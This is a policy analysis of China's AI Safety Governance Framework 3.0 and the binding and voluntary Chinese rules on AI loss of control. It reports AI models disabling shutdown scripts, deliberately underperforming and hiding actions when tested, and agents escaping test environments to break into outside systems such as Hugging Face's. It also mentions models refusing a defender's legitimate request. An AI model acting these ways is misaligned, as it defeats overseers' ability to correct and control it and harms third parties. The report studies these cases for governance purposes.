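On 14 September 2026, TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions among the flaws of AI models. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 had described AI competing with people for control as something that might happen. TC260 now cites cases that have already occurred. One closely matches a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models. Version 3.0 is still voluntary guidance, and its opening principles make AI innovation the "first task".

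### Recursive self-improvement

In the preface, TC260 describes a year of fast progress in which models became able to plan longer tasks, remember more and reason better, and agents spread from specialist uses to office assistants and phones. It says AI is moving from "answering questions" to "performing tasks". The committee sees two immediate dangers in this: automated attacks are changing the balance between hackers and defenders, and failures in computer systems increasingly cause harm in the physical world.

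On longer-term danger, TC260 writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速态势), in which models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively, much as in I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. The committee leaves open whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control, and asks for "attention and vigilance".

This goes further than the sudden leap in version 2.0, because TC260 considers the trend visible now. It is also clearer than the *Qiushi* essay published two months later, because TC260 uses the technical word for "recursive" (递归), while the essay's 智能爆发 could mean any surge in ability. But the preface gives no evidence for the trend, such as an example of a model that improved its successor or an estimate of how much AI research developers have handed over to AI, so it is better evidence of the drafters'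 worries than of how far self-improvement has gone.

Thorbecke (2026) cites the phrase in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, an opinion column in The Korea Times arguing that China and the United States should slow their AI race and let companies and researchers share safety information directly. TC260's preface and principles support international cooperation but do not call for a slowdown.

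### Misbehaviour as a flaw in the model

TC260 lists 17 inherent risks, meaning flaws in the technology itself. One is that a model's "behaviour departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期). To complete a task or reach a goal, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safety protections. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

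This differs from the loss-of-control scenario in the earlier versions in several ways:

| | Versions 1.0 and 2.0 | The inherent risk in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The future | The present |
| What leads to it | Fast progress or a sudden leap in intelligence | A model trying to complete its task |
| Behaviour | Gathering resources, self-copying, self-awareness, seeking power | Taking permissions and resources, bypassing protections, deception, refusal |
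| Class of risk | Application risk in 1.0, derivative risk in 2.0 | Inherent risk |

The most important difference is that the 2026 Framework gives misalignment as a cause of loss of control, whereas the 2024 and 2025 scenarios gave the AI no motive. For example, an agent told to make a slow program run faster may give itself administrator rights without authorisation because they would help with the job. It does not need to be self-aware or want power for its own sake to do this.

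Under "unreliable safety mechanisms", TC260 also uses the technical term for alignment, *duiqi*. It writes that insufficient "safety alignment" (安全对齐) during training can leave a model unable to internalise safety rules. TC260 therefore traces at least some unsafe behaviour to how developers train models, not only to attackers or careless users.

Misbehaviour is the only one of the 17 listed risks that TC260 illustrates with a boxed text. The box is better evidence that the drafters wanted readers to notice this risk than its place on the list, which does not make it a priority. The list also includes hallucinations, badly labelled training data and the danger that "certain countries" will cut off China's supply of chips.

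### The box on unintended behaviour

In this box, TC260 describes three kinds of case, which it attributes to "industry reports":

1. After a user ordered them to shut down, some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task.
2. Some models recognised that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a more favourable result.
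3. Models trying to improve their test scores used weaknesses in the test environment to break out of isolation and enter real outside systems.

The committee does not name the models or the reports. The shutdown case resembles an experiment that Palisade Research, an American group, reported in 2025. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving maths problems, even in some runs where it had been explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The testing case resembles work published in December 2024 by Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception. Several models deliberately did badly on arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove some of their knowledge.

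Researchers designed both experiments to create a conflict between a model's goal and what people wanted. The experiments show that models can behave in these ways, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. TC260 is suitably careful in attributing the behaviour to "individual models" (个别模型). The third kind of case is stronger evidence because the models entered real systems.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

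The incident took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was training or testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. One agent got around its set limits and broke into another company's systems. On 21 September, a United Nations scientific panel on AI reviewed the case in its first thematic brief. According to *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a report by 青州广电, a local broadcaster in Shandong, the agent broke out of isolation, deceived evaluators and tried to hide its cheating.

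The Framework's description closely matches the third case in the box. In both, an AI system trying to do well on a test escaped from an isolated environment and entered a real system outside it. The UN brief came out a week after the Framework, so the Framework's drafters must have used earlier reports. They may also have had more than one incident in mind. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a summer in which several AI agents hacked third parties during cybersecurity evaluations, and calls the Hugging Face case the most prominent.

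The intrusion was a failure of both alignment and containment. OpenAI wanted the agent to show its skills within limits, but the agent went outside them to get a good result. It was a weaker example of full loss of control, because people eventually stopped the agent. But they could correct it only after they found out what it was doing, and it had tried to keep them from finding out.

In the aftermath, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-source model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, after leading American models declined to help. The American models could not tell a defender from an attacker, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The article opens by saying that Hugging Face used the Chinese model "to rein in a rogue agent", but the company itself described the narrower task of analysing data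 from the hack.

The drafters may have had this in mind too. Users can reach closed models only through the developer, and TC260 criticises these models' safety mechanisms as opaque, hard for outsiders to audit and poor at distinguishing between situations. The last criticism fits the American models' refusal well. China Economic Review adds that Chinese state media present open source as an answer to an American "AI Iron Curtain", so criticising closed models also serves China's interests.

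However, the committee warns that people can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models, and that developers cannot send a fix to every copy or shut every copy down.

### The box on autonomous cyberattacks

The Framework's other box on autonomous behaviour is in the part about application risks. There, TC260 distinguishes between people using AI to attack computer systems and AI starting an attack itself. An agent with a legitimate task may break the rules, form the intention to attack "spontaneously" (自发) and carry out the attack alone. In serious cases, this could cause large-scale incidents without warning.

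The box explains that companies give agents permission to use networks, run programs and change files. If the limits on the model's behaviour, the isolation of its environment and live monitoring are all too weak, the agent can act directly on faulty reasoning. It may send commands to somebody else's server, whereas a chatbot with the same faulty reasoning would only produce bad text.

TC260 writes that in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken through the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks. A model that completes a simulated attack on request is showing skill and may be perfectly obedient, while one that leaves the test environment is ignoring a limit that people set. The two are most dangerous together, because a disobedient model needs skill to get out.

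The Framework describes the behaviour as a general property of advanced models, and nothing in either box suggests that the problem is only American. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had got around a British test environment in August, a month before the Framework appeared. The drafters could have blamed American companies by name for the summer's incidents, as they come close to doing over chip supplies. The general description makes the problem harder for Chinese developers to dismiss.

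### What follows from calling it a flaw

TC260 still lists escape from human control among the derivative risks. It says such risks "may even" appear, but does not claim that any system has permanently escaped. Version 3.0 therefore covers the problem both as behaviour that some models already show and as an outcome that could affect everyone.

Classifying the behaviour as a flaw makes it easier to assign responsibility. One of the Framework's principles calls for separate safety responsibilities for developers, service providers and users. A company that trains a model can reasonably be expected to look for its flaws before release, whereas no single company is responsible for AI's effects on civilisation. A regulator could ask whether the developer had tested for shutdown resistance and what it found.

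A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them may pass every one, so this flaw is harder to detect than a tendency to give false answers, which usually shows up during evaluation. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour challenges the effectiveness of safety evaluations and people's ability to control and interrupt AI. It also lists poor explainability as an inherent risk, because developers cannot easily trace an abnormal output to its cause.

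"Behaviour departs from expectations" may also sound like an ordinary software fault. A company could then respond by fixing each incident as it arises, for example by closing the gap in the test environment that an agent used to escape. That fix would be worth making, but it would leave the more basic problem raised in the box on unintended behaviour. The agent was disposed to escape, and it might look for another gap.

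### Human control, agents and grading

The principle on preventing loss of control states most directly what TC260 wants. It calls for stronger prevention of "prominent risks" such as loss of control over agents' behaviour (智能体行为失控), and for AI to remain under human control at all times. The Framework also calls for arrangements that leave the final decision to people. The principle's sentences have no grammatical subject, as is common in Chinese official writing, so it is unclear whether a ministry, a developer or the company using an agent must ensure human control.

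Agents get their own category of application risk, with four parts:

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | An agent has more access than its task requires |
| Reasoning and planning | It misunderstands the request or drifts away from it |
| Tools and execution | An attacker tampers with a tool that it uses |
| Memory | False or poisoned records lead it to a wrong decision |

Most of these are security problems in which an outsider exploits the agent. The risk in reasoning and planning is the closest to misalignment, but even there TC260 mentions "goal hijacking", in which an attacker gives the agent a new aim. Limiting an agent's permissions would help against both attacks and misalignment, because an agent that cannot open a company's payment system cannot misuse it, whether the attempt comes from an attacker or from the agent's own plan.

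In the section on robots and other machines with AI, the word *shikong* also covers ordinary faults, as it did in part of version 1.0. TC260 warns that one unit going out of control (单体失控) in an automated warehouse or a group of drones could set off a chain of accidents.

An appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up nine of the 48 pages of the Chinese text, while the countermeasures for all derivative risks together take up less than two. Page counts are a rough measure, but they suggest that the drafters put much more work into systems that companies are installing now than into AI's wider effects on society. The drafters could draw on guidelines on agents from May 2026, which, according to Geopolitechs, had already dealt at length with decision boundaries and human oversight.

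The 2026 Framework's principle on grading risk uses the same three factors as version 2.0, none of which measures how a system tends to behave. That omission is harder to justify now that TC260 lists deception as a known flaw.

TC260 also promotes regulatory "sandboxes", in which officials let companies try out new products under supervision, with room to make mistakes and correct them. These are different from the isolated test environments that the agents escaped from. Regulatory sandboxes could give regulators early experience of how agents behave, but they would be unsuitable for a model that might attack outside systems, unless the technical isolation was much better than in the cases described in the box.

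### Phrases from Xi's speech

The drafters took several phrases from Xi's speech in Shanghai two months earlier, mostly for the principles:

| Xi in July 2026 | TC260 in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response | The same four, in the same order, in the principle on loss of control |
| Securing a safety "bottom line" and preventing misuse | The same, with "malicious use" added |
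| AI "always under human control" | The same |
| Equal weight to development and safety | The same, in the introduction to the principles |
| The World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi had just welcomed | A platform for international cooperation on safety |

The preface also mentions four "questions of the times" (时代之问) about AI, probably an allusion to the speech, in which Xi made four points. The English translation also shows some influence from the speech. Its table of contents translates "derivative" risks as "secondary" in one heading, as in the official English version of the speech, and as "derivative" in another.

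Xi's drafters seem to have borrowed the term "derivative risks" from the Framework, so by September the two had influenced each other. Quoting Xi gives TC260's technical document some political weight. An official who thinks human control of agents is a distraction would now have to explain why the general secretary's words do not apply. But the phrases it took from Xi are general. The references to deception, shutdown scripts and attacks on outside systems are the committee's own and do not carry his authority.

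TC260 hopes for a global governance framework with "broad consensus", a phrase that did not start with Xi. It repeats an earlier official speech at the Shanghai conference. MIRI quotes that speech among its signs of Chinese willingness to cooperate.

### Innovation as the "first task"

In its introduction to the principles, TC260 asks readers to "take promoting AI innovation and development as the first task" (以促进人工智能创新发展为第一要务). It then makes preventing and defusing safety risks the starting point and ultimate purpose of governance. Towards the end, the committee calls for active study of "consensus norms" for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (灾难性风险).

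The Party has long used "first task" as a stock phrase about development in general. The drafters kept innovation first even after a year of escapes and intrusions, but this does not show that the regulator has become less cautious, because version 1.0 had the same priority. The call for norms is much weaker than the call for innovation. Study may eventually lead to norms, but the sentence does not specify who would write them, what counts as a catastrophe or what a developer should do in the meantime.

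The principle on tolerance and caution is firmer. TC260 wants regulators to be tolerant towards AI research and use, but also to act promptly against risks to the public, national security and "human survival and development". This allows intervention in extreme cases but does not define when a case is extreme. If a Chinese company were about to release a profitable model and found that it hides its abilities in tests, an official could cite the "first task" to justify releasing it or the passage on human survival to justify waiting.

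### How state media and Chinese scholars presented it

The official notice of the release, which Xinhua republished, refers to new trends, updated risk categories and the principle of keeping AI safe and controllable. It does not use the word *shikong* or mention that models had deceived evaluators or broken into real systems.

State broadcaster CCTV interviewed Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen described the yearly revisions as governance by "small steps, fast pace" (小步快跑) and the attention to agents as the main change in version 3.0. Wen explained that people carried their real-world activities into virtual space in the internet age, and that agents reverse this because their actions in virtual space now affect the physical world.

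The interviewer asked how the Framework could change what companies do when it is not a compulsory law. Wen compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct, so companies have reason to check themselves against it first. Following the guidance should also help them win customers' trust. In the English excerpts in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the Framework is "not mandatory" but "serves as a benchmark".

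Wen's account of informal pressure is plausible, because earlier voluntary TC260 documents have worked this way. Such pressure works best where a regulator can measure compliance. An inspector can check whether an agent has excessive permissions, but would find it hard to measure whether a company has kept AI "always under human control".

Wen told CCTV that there is no fixed balance point between safety and innovation, and that safety measures should match the level of risk found along the way. Wen also warned that innovation without safety could become destructive. In the China Daily excerpts, Wen does not discuss deception, resistance to shutdown or self-improving AI.

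Another CCTV report, on 17 September, focused on the duties of companies, which it said should build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal from the market. It quoted specialists from two of the bodies that helped draft the Framework. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre was more critical, saying China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data and hidden back doors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails.

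Wang did not mention tests for models that recognise they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and the report does not mention loss of control.

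## What has become binding: laws, rules and standards

Chinese documents that mention losing control of AI put almost no enforceable duties on companies. The AI rules that companies must obey mostly concern other things, and the most demanding ones cover what chatbots and image generators produce. The May 2026 guidelines on agents list loss of control as a security risk, but three agencies issued them as "opinions", which are not enforceable under Chinese law. China still has no general AI law, although officials said in August and November 2026 that work on one was speeding up.

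| Instrument | Legal force | Who should do what | Penalty | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding rule | Certain providers assess and file their services | Warning, suspension, or penalties under other laws | No, mainly content |
| Generative AI standard, 2025 | Recommended, but used in filing | Providers filter data and test outputs | None of its own | No |
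| National emergency plan, 2025 | Directs officials | Governments monitor AI safety | Discipline for officials | Not specified |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, 2026 | Law | The state supports AI and strengthens supervision | None attached | Not specified |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026–2030 | Directs officials | Governments develop AI and improve its governance | None for companies | Not specified |
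| Agent guidelines, 2026 | Opinions | Agencies and industry develop controls | None | Yes, as one risk among several |
| Draft standards system, 2025 | Work plan | TC260 writes standards | None | Only through the Framework |
| Risk-grading standard | Planned | TC260 and volunteers draft it | None | Indirectly |

### Filing a generative AI service

The interim measures on generative AI, binding since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must assess its safety and file with the authorities. Regulators punish violations under the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws do not cover a violation, Article 21 of the measures lets regulators issue a warning, order the provider to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

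The details are in a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Companies may legally ignore it, because it is only a recommended standard, but its drafters wrote it to support filing. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, predicted from the 2024 draft that it might become binding in practice. The procedure has roughly five steps:

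1. The company samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".
2. It compiles at least 10,000 keywords and at least 2,000 test questions.
3. It tests the model. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks in the standard. Separate questions check that the model refuses what it should refuse and answers what it should answer.
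4. It sends the authorities its rules for labelling data, its keywords and its test questions.
5. The authorities run their own tests before the service opens.

A company may hire an outside agency for the third step, but according to Bit Wise almost none do. Provincial CAC offices often want better scores than the standard requires, so NetEase, which sells compliance services, recommends preparing 5,000 to 10,000 questions. In 2024, lawyers who had guided companies through the process told ChinaTalk that the procedures were poorly formalised and kept changing (*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*). Even so, 302 services had completed filing by the end of that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*.

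### What the test questions cover

The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each of its 31 risks:

| Category | Risks | Questions per risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
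| Inaccurate or unreliable answers | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| All | 31 | | 1,130 |

The first two categories account for 850 of the 1,130 questions, or 75 per cent. The first includes terrorism, pornography and false information as well as subversion and separatism, so the two categories are not purely political. The full bank must have at least 2,000 questions. In a bank of exactly 2,000, the company can divide the other 870 as it likes, so these two categories could make up anywhere from 43 to 86 per cent of the total.

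In a broader sense the share is 100 per cent, because every question tests what the model generates. The test would not reveal whether a model that gives 2,000 acceptable answers could still disable a shutdown script when working as an agent. The standard also covers only services offered to the public, not experimental models inside a laboratory.

A few other requirements could help people keep control of a system. Providers must inspect models for back doors, prepare emergency measures, and protect services used for automatic control or critical infrastructure in proportion to the risk. None of these requirements is presented as a safeguard against a model that resists human control.

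### The warning that disappeared

The filing rules once mentioned AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. The current standard developed from a technical document that TC260 released on 29 February 2024. In that document's general provisions, TC260 told companies to conduct a safety assessment when they file. In the same chapter, it told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to "exercise caution" toward such AI. It also mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons.

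This warning is probably the closest that language about loss of control has come to a working legal procedure. It appeared just over six months before the first Framework, in a document that companies could not safely ignore. But TC260 did not explain what it meant by caution. The warning was also outside the chapter on safety assessment, so companies did not have to test for deception or report results.

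When the drafters turned the document into a national standard, they removed the warning, its only reference to AI that deceives people or copies itself. Bit Wise noticed that the warning was missing from the May 2024 draft, and the requirements in the final version do not include it either. The drafters may have thought that a standard should contain only things a company can check, or that the Framework, then only months away, was a better place for long-term risks.

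### The national emergency plan

The Central Committee and the State Council published a new version of the national emergency plan on 25 February 2025, the first in almost 20 years, according to a Peking University newsletter on city governance. The plan directs Party and state officials across the country. In the text that Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed, AI safety (人工智能安全) comes last on a long list of things that local governments and departments should monitor, which also includes the weather, earthquakes, epidemics, food and drugs, and unusual movements in finance.

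In this plan, the leadership gave identifiable officials a task, which it had not done in the Third Plenum's clause on AI safety. They should improve their monitoring networks, share information and report early signs of an emergency. But the plan does not explain what counts as an early sign in AI, so a city could monitor for deepfake fraud and reasonably believe it had complied.

The plan's list of emergencies also omits AI. It includes cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents, and assigns their coordination to the CAC under its Party name. Suppose an agent escaped from a company's test environment and broke into a hospital's computers. Officials could treat this as a cybersecurity incident, and the company would have to act at once and report truthfully to the local authorities. If the agent had instead copied itself to rented servers without damaging anything, it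 would be much less clear whether an emergency had begun.

Under one general instruction, officials should raise the level of response decisively for extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous, instead of waiting for the usual thresholds. The instruction was not written with AI specifically in mind, but it would suit a serious loss of control well because it would allow a fast response to an event that nobody had planned for.

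The plan's penalties apply mainly to officials. Local Party and government leaders are responsible for emergency work, and those who fail to prepare plans or hold drills can be disciplined. For other violations, the plan refers to existing laws and Party regulations. It creates no new offence for AI developers.

### The amended Cybersecurity Law

An amendment that added AI to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. The national legislature's Standing Committee adopted it on 28 October 2025, after some of the committee's members, local governments and members of the public asked for the law to address AI, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025). NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the CAC's Party office as one of the two principal drafters.

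The new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law mostly lists what the state will do. According to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025), the state will support basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, improve ethical standards, and strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision. These are the state's promises about its own work, so developers cannot violate them or be punished under the article.

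The amendment raised the maximum fines for failing to meet cybersecurity duties, as the Library of Congress reports in *China* (2026). An operator of critical infrastructure can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about 1.43 million US dollars) if its failure has especially grave results, such as the loss of a system's main functions. The previous maximum was 1 million yuan. For other network operators, the maximum rose from 100,000 to 2 million yuan.

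These fines could apply to some consequences of losing control. If an agent shut down part of a power grid, regulators could fine the electricity company for protecting its network badly, but they would have to show that it had breached an ordinary cybersecurity duty. Any fine would fall on the electricity company, even if another company had developed the agent. A developer whose model resisted shutdown in a test, without harming a network, would be unlikely to be fined under this law.

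The amendment also extended the law's reach abroad from attacks on China's critical infrastructure to any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, with possible sanctions if the consequences are grave. China might use this against a foreign company whose AI agent broke into Chinese systems, though the law does not specify how to treat an intrusion that nobody ordered.

Article 20 may matter most as the legal basis ministries need for later rules, because a national law now mentions AI risk assessment and safety supervision. The CAC could cite the article in a rule on dangerous models, though a company could argue that such a general sentence does not authorise any particular duty.

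### The 15th Five-Year Plan

Five-year plans set goals for governments and do not bind companies directly. The Central Committee's proposals for the 15th plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, were adopted in October 2025 and called for stronger AI governance and better laws, policies, application norms and ethical standards. Xi had given the Politburo almost the same list that April. In March 2026 the state's economic planners also called for faster work on a framework against AI safety risks. None of these passages distinguishes loss of control from the other dangers of AI.

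Local governments turn national goals into local targets. In *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), Chongqing's city government (重庆市人民政府) wants its core AI industries to exceed 250 billion yuan by 2030 and adoption of agents and new AI devices to exceed 90 per cent. It also wants its system for AI safety governance and regulation to be "basically sound" (基本健全) by 2030. Beijing can check the growth figures, but the city has much more room to declare the safety goal met, which gives officials with limited time a reason to work on growth first.

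### The guidelines on agents

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry jointly issued guidelines on agents. An official said in the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) that they were issued because agents have a high degree of autonomy and extensive permissions, which create risks including privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and "behavioural loss-of-control" (行为失控). Here *shikong* (失控) clearly refers to what the AI system itself does.

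The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) has 38 numbered items. Ten are about safety and governance, while 19 describe uses the government wants to promote, including power dispatching, credit approval and help with court cases. The agencies want agents to spread gradually, starting with the easier uses.

Several of the ten safety items would help people keep control of agents. The agencies want developers to build rules and guardrails into agents, and to create a traceable record of what agents do in important settings. They also ask for tools that can discover, interrupt and block improper behaviour, and then restore normal operation. The agencies list "loss of operational control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and system vulnerabilities. Most of these risks are attacks or technical faults,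 so the agencies do not seem to have been thinking mainly about an agent with goals of its own.

The guidelines' passage on detecting and stopping improper behaviour is about developing better tools for the whole industry, and the guidelines set no deadline, test or penalty for a developer that does nothing. The Straits Times overstated this in its September article on China's preparations, which reported that the guidelines "require developers" to improve their ability to detect and stop such behaviour.

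The guidelines' most forceful item divides agents into two groups. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators will decide which uses are allowed and can require filing, testing and product recalls. Oversight of agents for entertainment and office work will rely mostly on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. But regulators must impose filing, testing and recalls "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so they need a legal basis outside the guidelines.

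The division depends on where companies use an agent and how much harm it might do there. An office agent could be extremely capable and still fall into the lightly regulated group. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in training or testing and had no commercial use, so they would have been hard to place in a system that sorts agents by use.

Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider catastrophic stories about agents unrealistic because they assume unlimited resources and permissions, whereas people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, and can shut it down. This is a good argument for an ordinary shopping agent whose bank refuses payments above a limit. It is less convincing for an agent that can find a way around its limits, as the Hugging Face case showed two months after the guidelines came out.

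### Final human authority from principle to guideline

The idea that people should make the final decision moved from one document to another in less than eight months. In September 2025, the second Framework called for a "human control system" at critical stages to keep final decision-making authority with people. TC260 put this in an appendix to a voluntary document and addressed it to anyone working with AI.

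In May 2026, the same idea appeared in the agent guidelines, now with the names of three powerful agencies on it. They also made it more practical by calling for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that an agent may make after the user authorises them
- decisions that an agent may make on its own

Users must keep the right to know about the third kind and have the final say over them. An agent must not go beyond what the user authorised. A company could apply this by designing an office purchasing agent that compares prices on its own, asks before placing an order, and leaves the choice of a new supplier to the manager.

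The change from "humans" to "users" also made the principle narrower. A user with bad intentions can have full authority over an agent and direct it to attack somebody. The guidelines cover products, but the most dangerous system might still be in a laboratory, where there may be no user in the ordinary sense, only researchers running thousands of tests at once.

Suppose the purchasing agent exceeds its limit and orders 50,000 yuan of equipment without asking, because its developer never built in a confirmation step. Regulators cannot punish the developer merely for ignoring the guidelines or the Framework. They could act if the agent also leaked personal information or damaged a network, because other laws cover those harms. The customer might have a claim for the money. If the manager noticed the order and cancelled it in time, there would probably be no harm to punish, even though the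 developer had completely ignored the principle.

Companies could still face informal pressure to follow the guidelines. The agencies propose a voluntary credit system in which industry bodies would rate companies and take lawful disciplinary action against misconduct such as hiding information about defects. A company that wants government customers might comply to avoid a bad rating. But the industry would be judging its own members, and the listed examples of misconduct do not include an agent that overrides its user.

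The guidelines support writing mandatory standards for agents in health care, transport, the media and public security, which could create a much firmer duty. If the health care standard required that humans keep final authority, a company could lose access to the market for selling a medical agent that didn't comply. So far, the principle has moved from a technical committee to three government agencies without becoming enforceable.

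### The standards plan and the grading standard

In early 2025, TC260 began planning how to turn the Framework into standards. From 26 January to 21 February, it sought comments on a draft "AI Safety Standards System", which matched existing and future standards to the risks in version 1.0 of the Framework. MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025) lists the draft's parts, including basic standards, management, key technologies, and testing and evaluation.

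SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025) counts what existed at the time:

| Type | Published | In development |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standards | 0 | 1 |
| Recommended national standards | 12 | 6 |
| Technical documents | 1 | 0 |
| Implementation guidelines | 3 | 1 |

Only one of the 24 texts was going to be mandatory, almost certainly the standard on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect that September. The first standard to become compulsory was again about content, and its labels help people recognise fake videos but not stop an agent.

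The draft standards system follows the Framework's risk categories, and version 1.0 of the Framework listed uncontrollable AI under ethical risks. Standards on uncontrollable AI would therefore be grouped with work on discrimination and social values, although engineers would need to write the tests for shutdown and self-copying. Nobody has an obvious reason to begin such tests under this arrangement, though it does not prevent them.

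Work on how agents connect with each other has moved faster. According to a list of new rules from the law firm Han Kun, the authorities issued eight guidance documents on the subject on 22 May 2026, two weeks after the agent guidelines. Companies have a commercial reason to help write common protocols, which their agents need before they can trade or share tasks, but less reason to hurry a test that might delay a product.

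The planned standard on risk grading could matter more. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 invited organisations to help draft it ten days after version 2.0 of the Framework came out in September 2025. It would formalise the Framework's scheme for grading systems by intelligence, use and scale. Whether TC260 has finished it is unconfirmed.

A grade could supply the thresholds that other rules lack, though it would carry no penalty by itself. Regulators might require every agent above a certain grade to go through the filing, testing and recall procedures in the agent guidelines. Because the Framework grades agents on intelligence as well as use, this could also cover a very capable office agent that the guidelines would leave to self-regulation. A ministry would first have to write the grade into a binding rule.

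Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn the Framework into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does with its own voluntary guidance. The labelling standard supports their prediction. On loss of control, however, more than a year later China has only a planned grading standard and a set of unenforceable guidelines. This slow progress does not prove that the regulator lacks interest, because a good standard takes time to write, particularly when researchers have no reliable way to test for deception.

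### The missing AI law

By October 2025, the plan for a single comprehensive AI law had stalled. Caixin Global (2025) described the new article in the Cybersecurity Law as part of a shift to a more flexible approach.

The government has since sounded more eager to legislate. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster progress on laws for the "healthy development" of AI, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The plan also listed laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, so China could end up with several separate laws instead of one.

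In August, Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reported. Research usually comes before a formal draft, so Sun's statement may sound like a bigger commitment than it was. Sun was also speaking to foreign governments, and the Foreign Ministry does not draft domestic technology law.

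In a stronger statement on 3 November, the economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The standards may matter more for loss of control, because a life cycle normally includes training and testing, whereas the generative AI rules apply only once a company offers a service to the public. Standards for those earlier stages could cover an experimental model before anyone sells it. The agency's statement did not create a duty to test or control such models, and a recommended standard would not create one either.

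No official draft of a general AI law is public, but scholars have published their own drafts. A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released the *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, 2023) in August 2023. A later draft by another group, including the law professors Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun, sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for the misuse of AI. CSET translated this draft as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*.

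Zhang and Yang's group would also place extra duties on "critical" AI, including foundation models above certain levels of computing power, size or use. That would bring the most capable models under the law even if nobody had yet put them to a sensitive use. The agent guidelines have no threshold of this kind. The proposal is unofficial, but Zhang is also one of the named drafters of the generative AI standard.

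## What regulators, state institutes and developers do about it

By late 2026, a Chinese state institute was testing whether AI models exceed their authority, and several developers had started to publish work on frontier risks. But there is no public case of a Chinese authority delaying or recalling a model, or fining its developer, over loss of control. In August 2026, an American security firm reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got out of a test environment, and the authorities seem to have made no public response.

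### CAICT's reproduction tests

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has tried to reproduce cases of models exceeding their authority. Hu Naying, a deputy director of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, reported the results in *AI越界警示* (October 2026), an article for the state newspaper Xinhua Daily Telegraph. Under certain test conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems. CAICT also found that a model may widen the scope of its actions on its own when something blocks its goal.

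Hu did not name the models, describe the test conditions or give the number of runs, and no fuller report seems to be public. It is unclear whether the "real systems" belonged to outsiders or were working computers that CAICT had set up as targets. The result is therefore weak evidence of how common the behaviour is, or of whether Chinese models are more prone to it than American ones. But a Chinese state institute has seen the behaviour in its own tests and does not have to rely on American companies' accounts.

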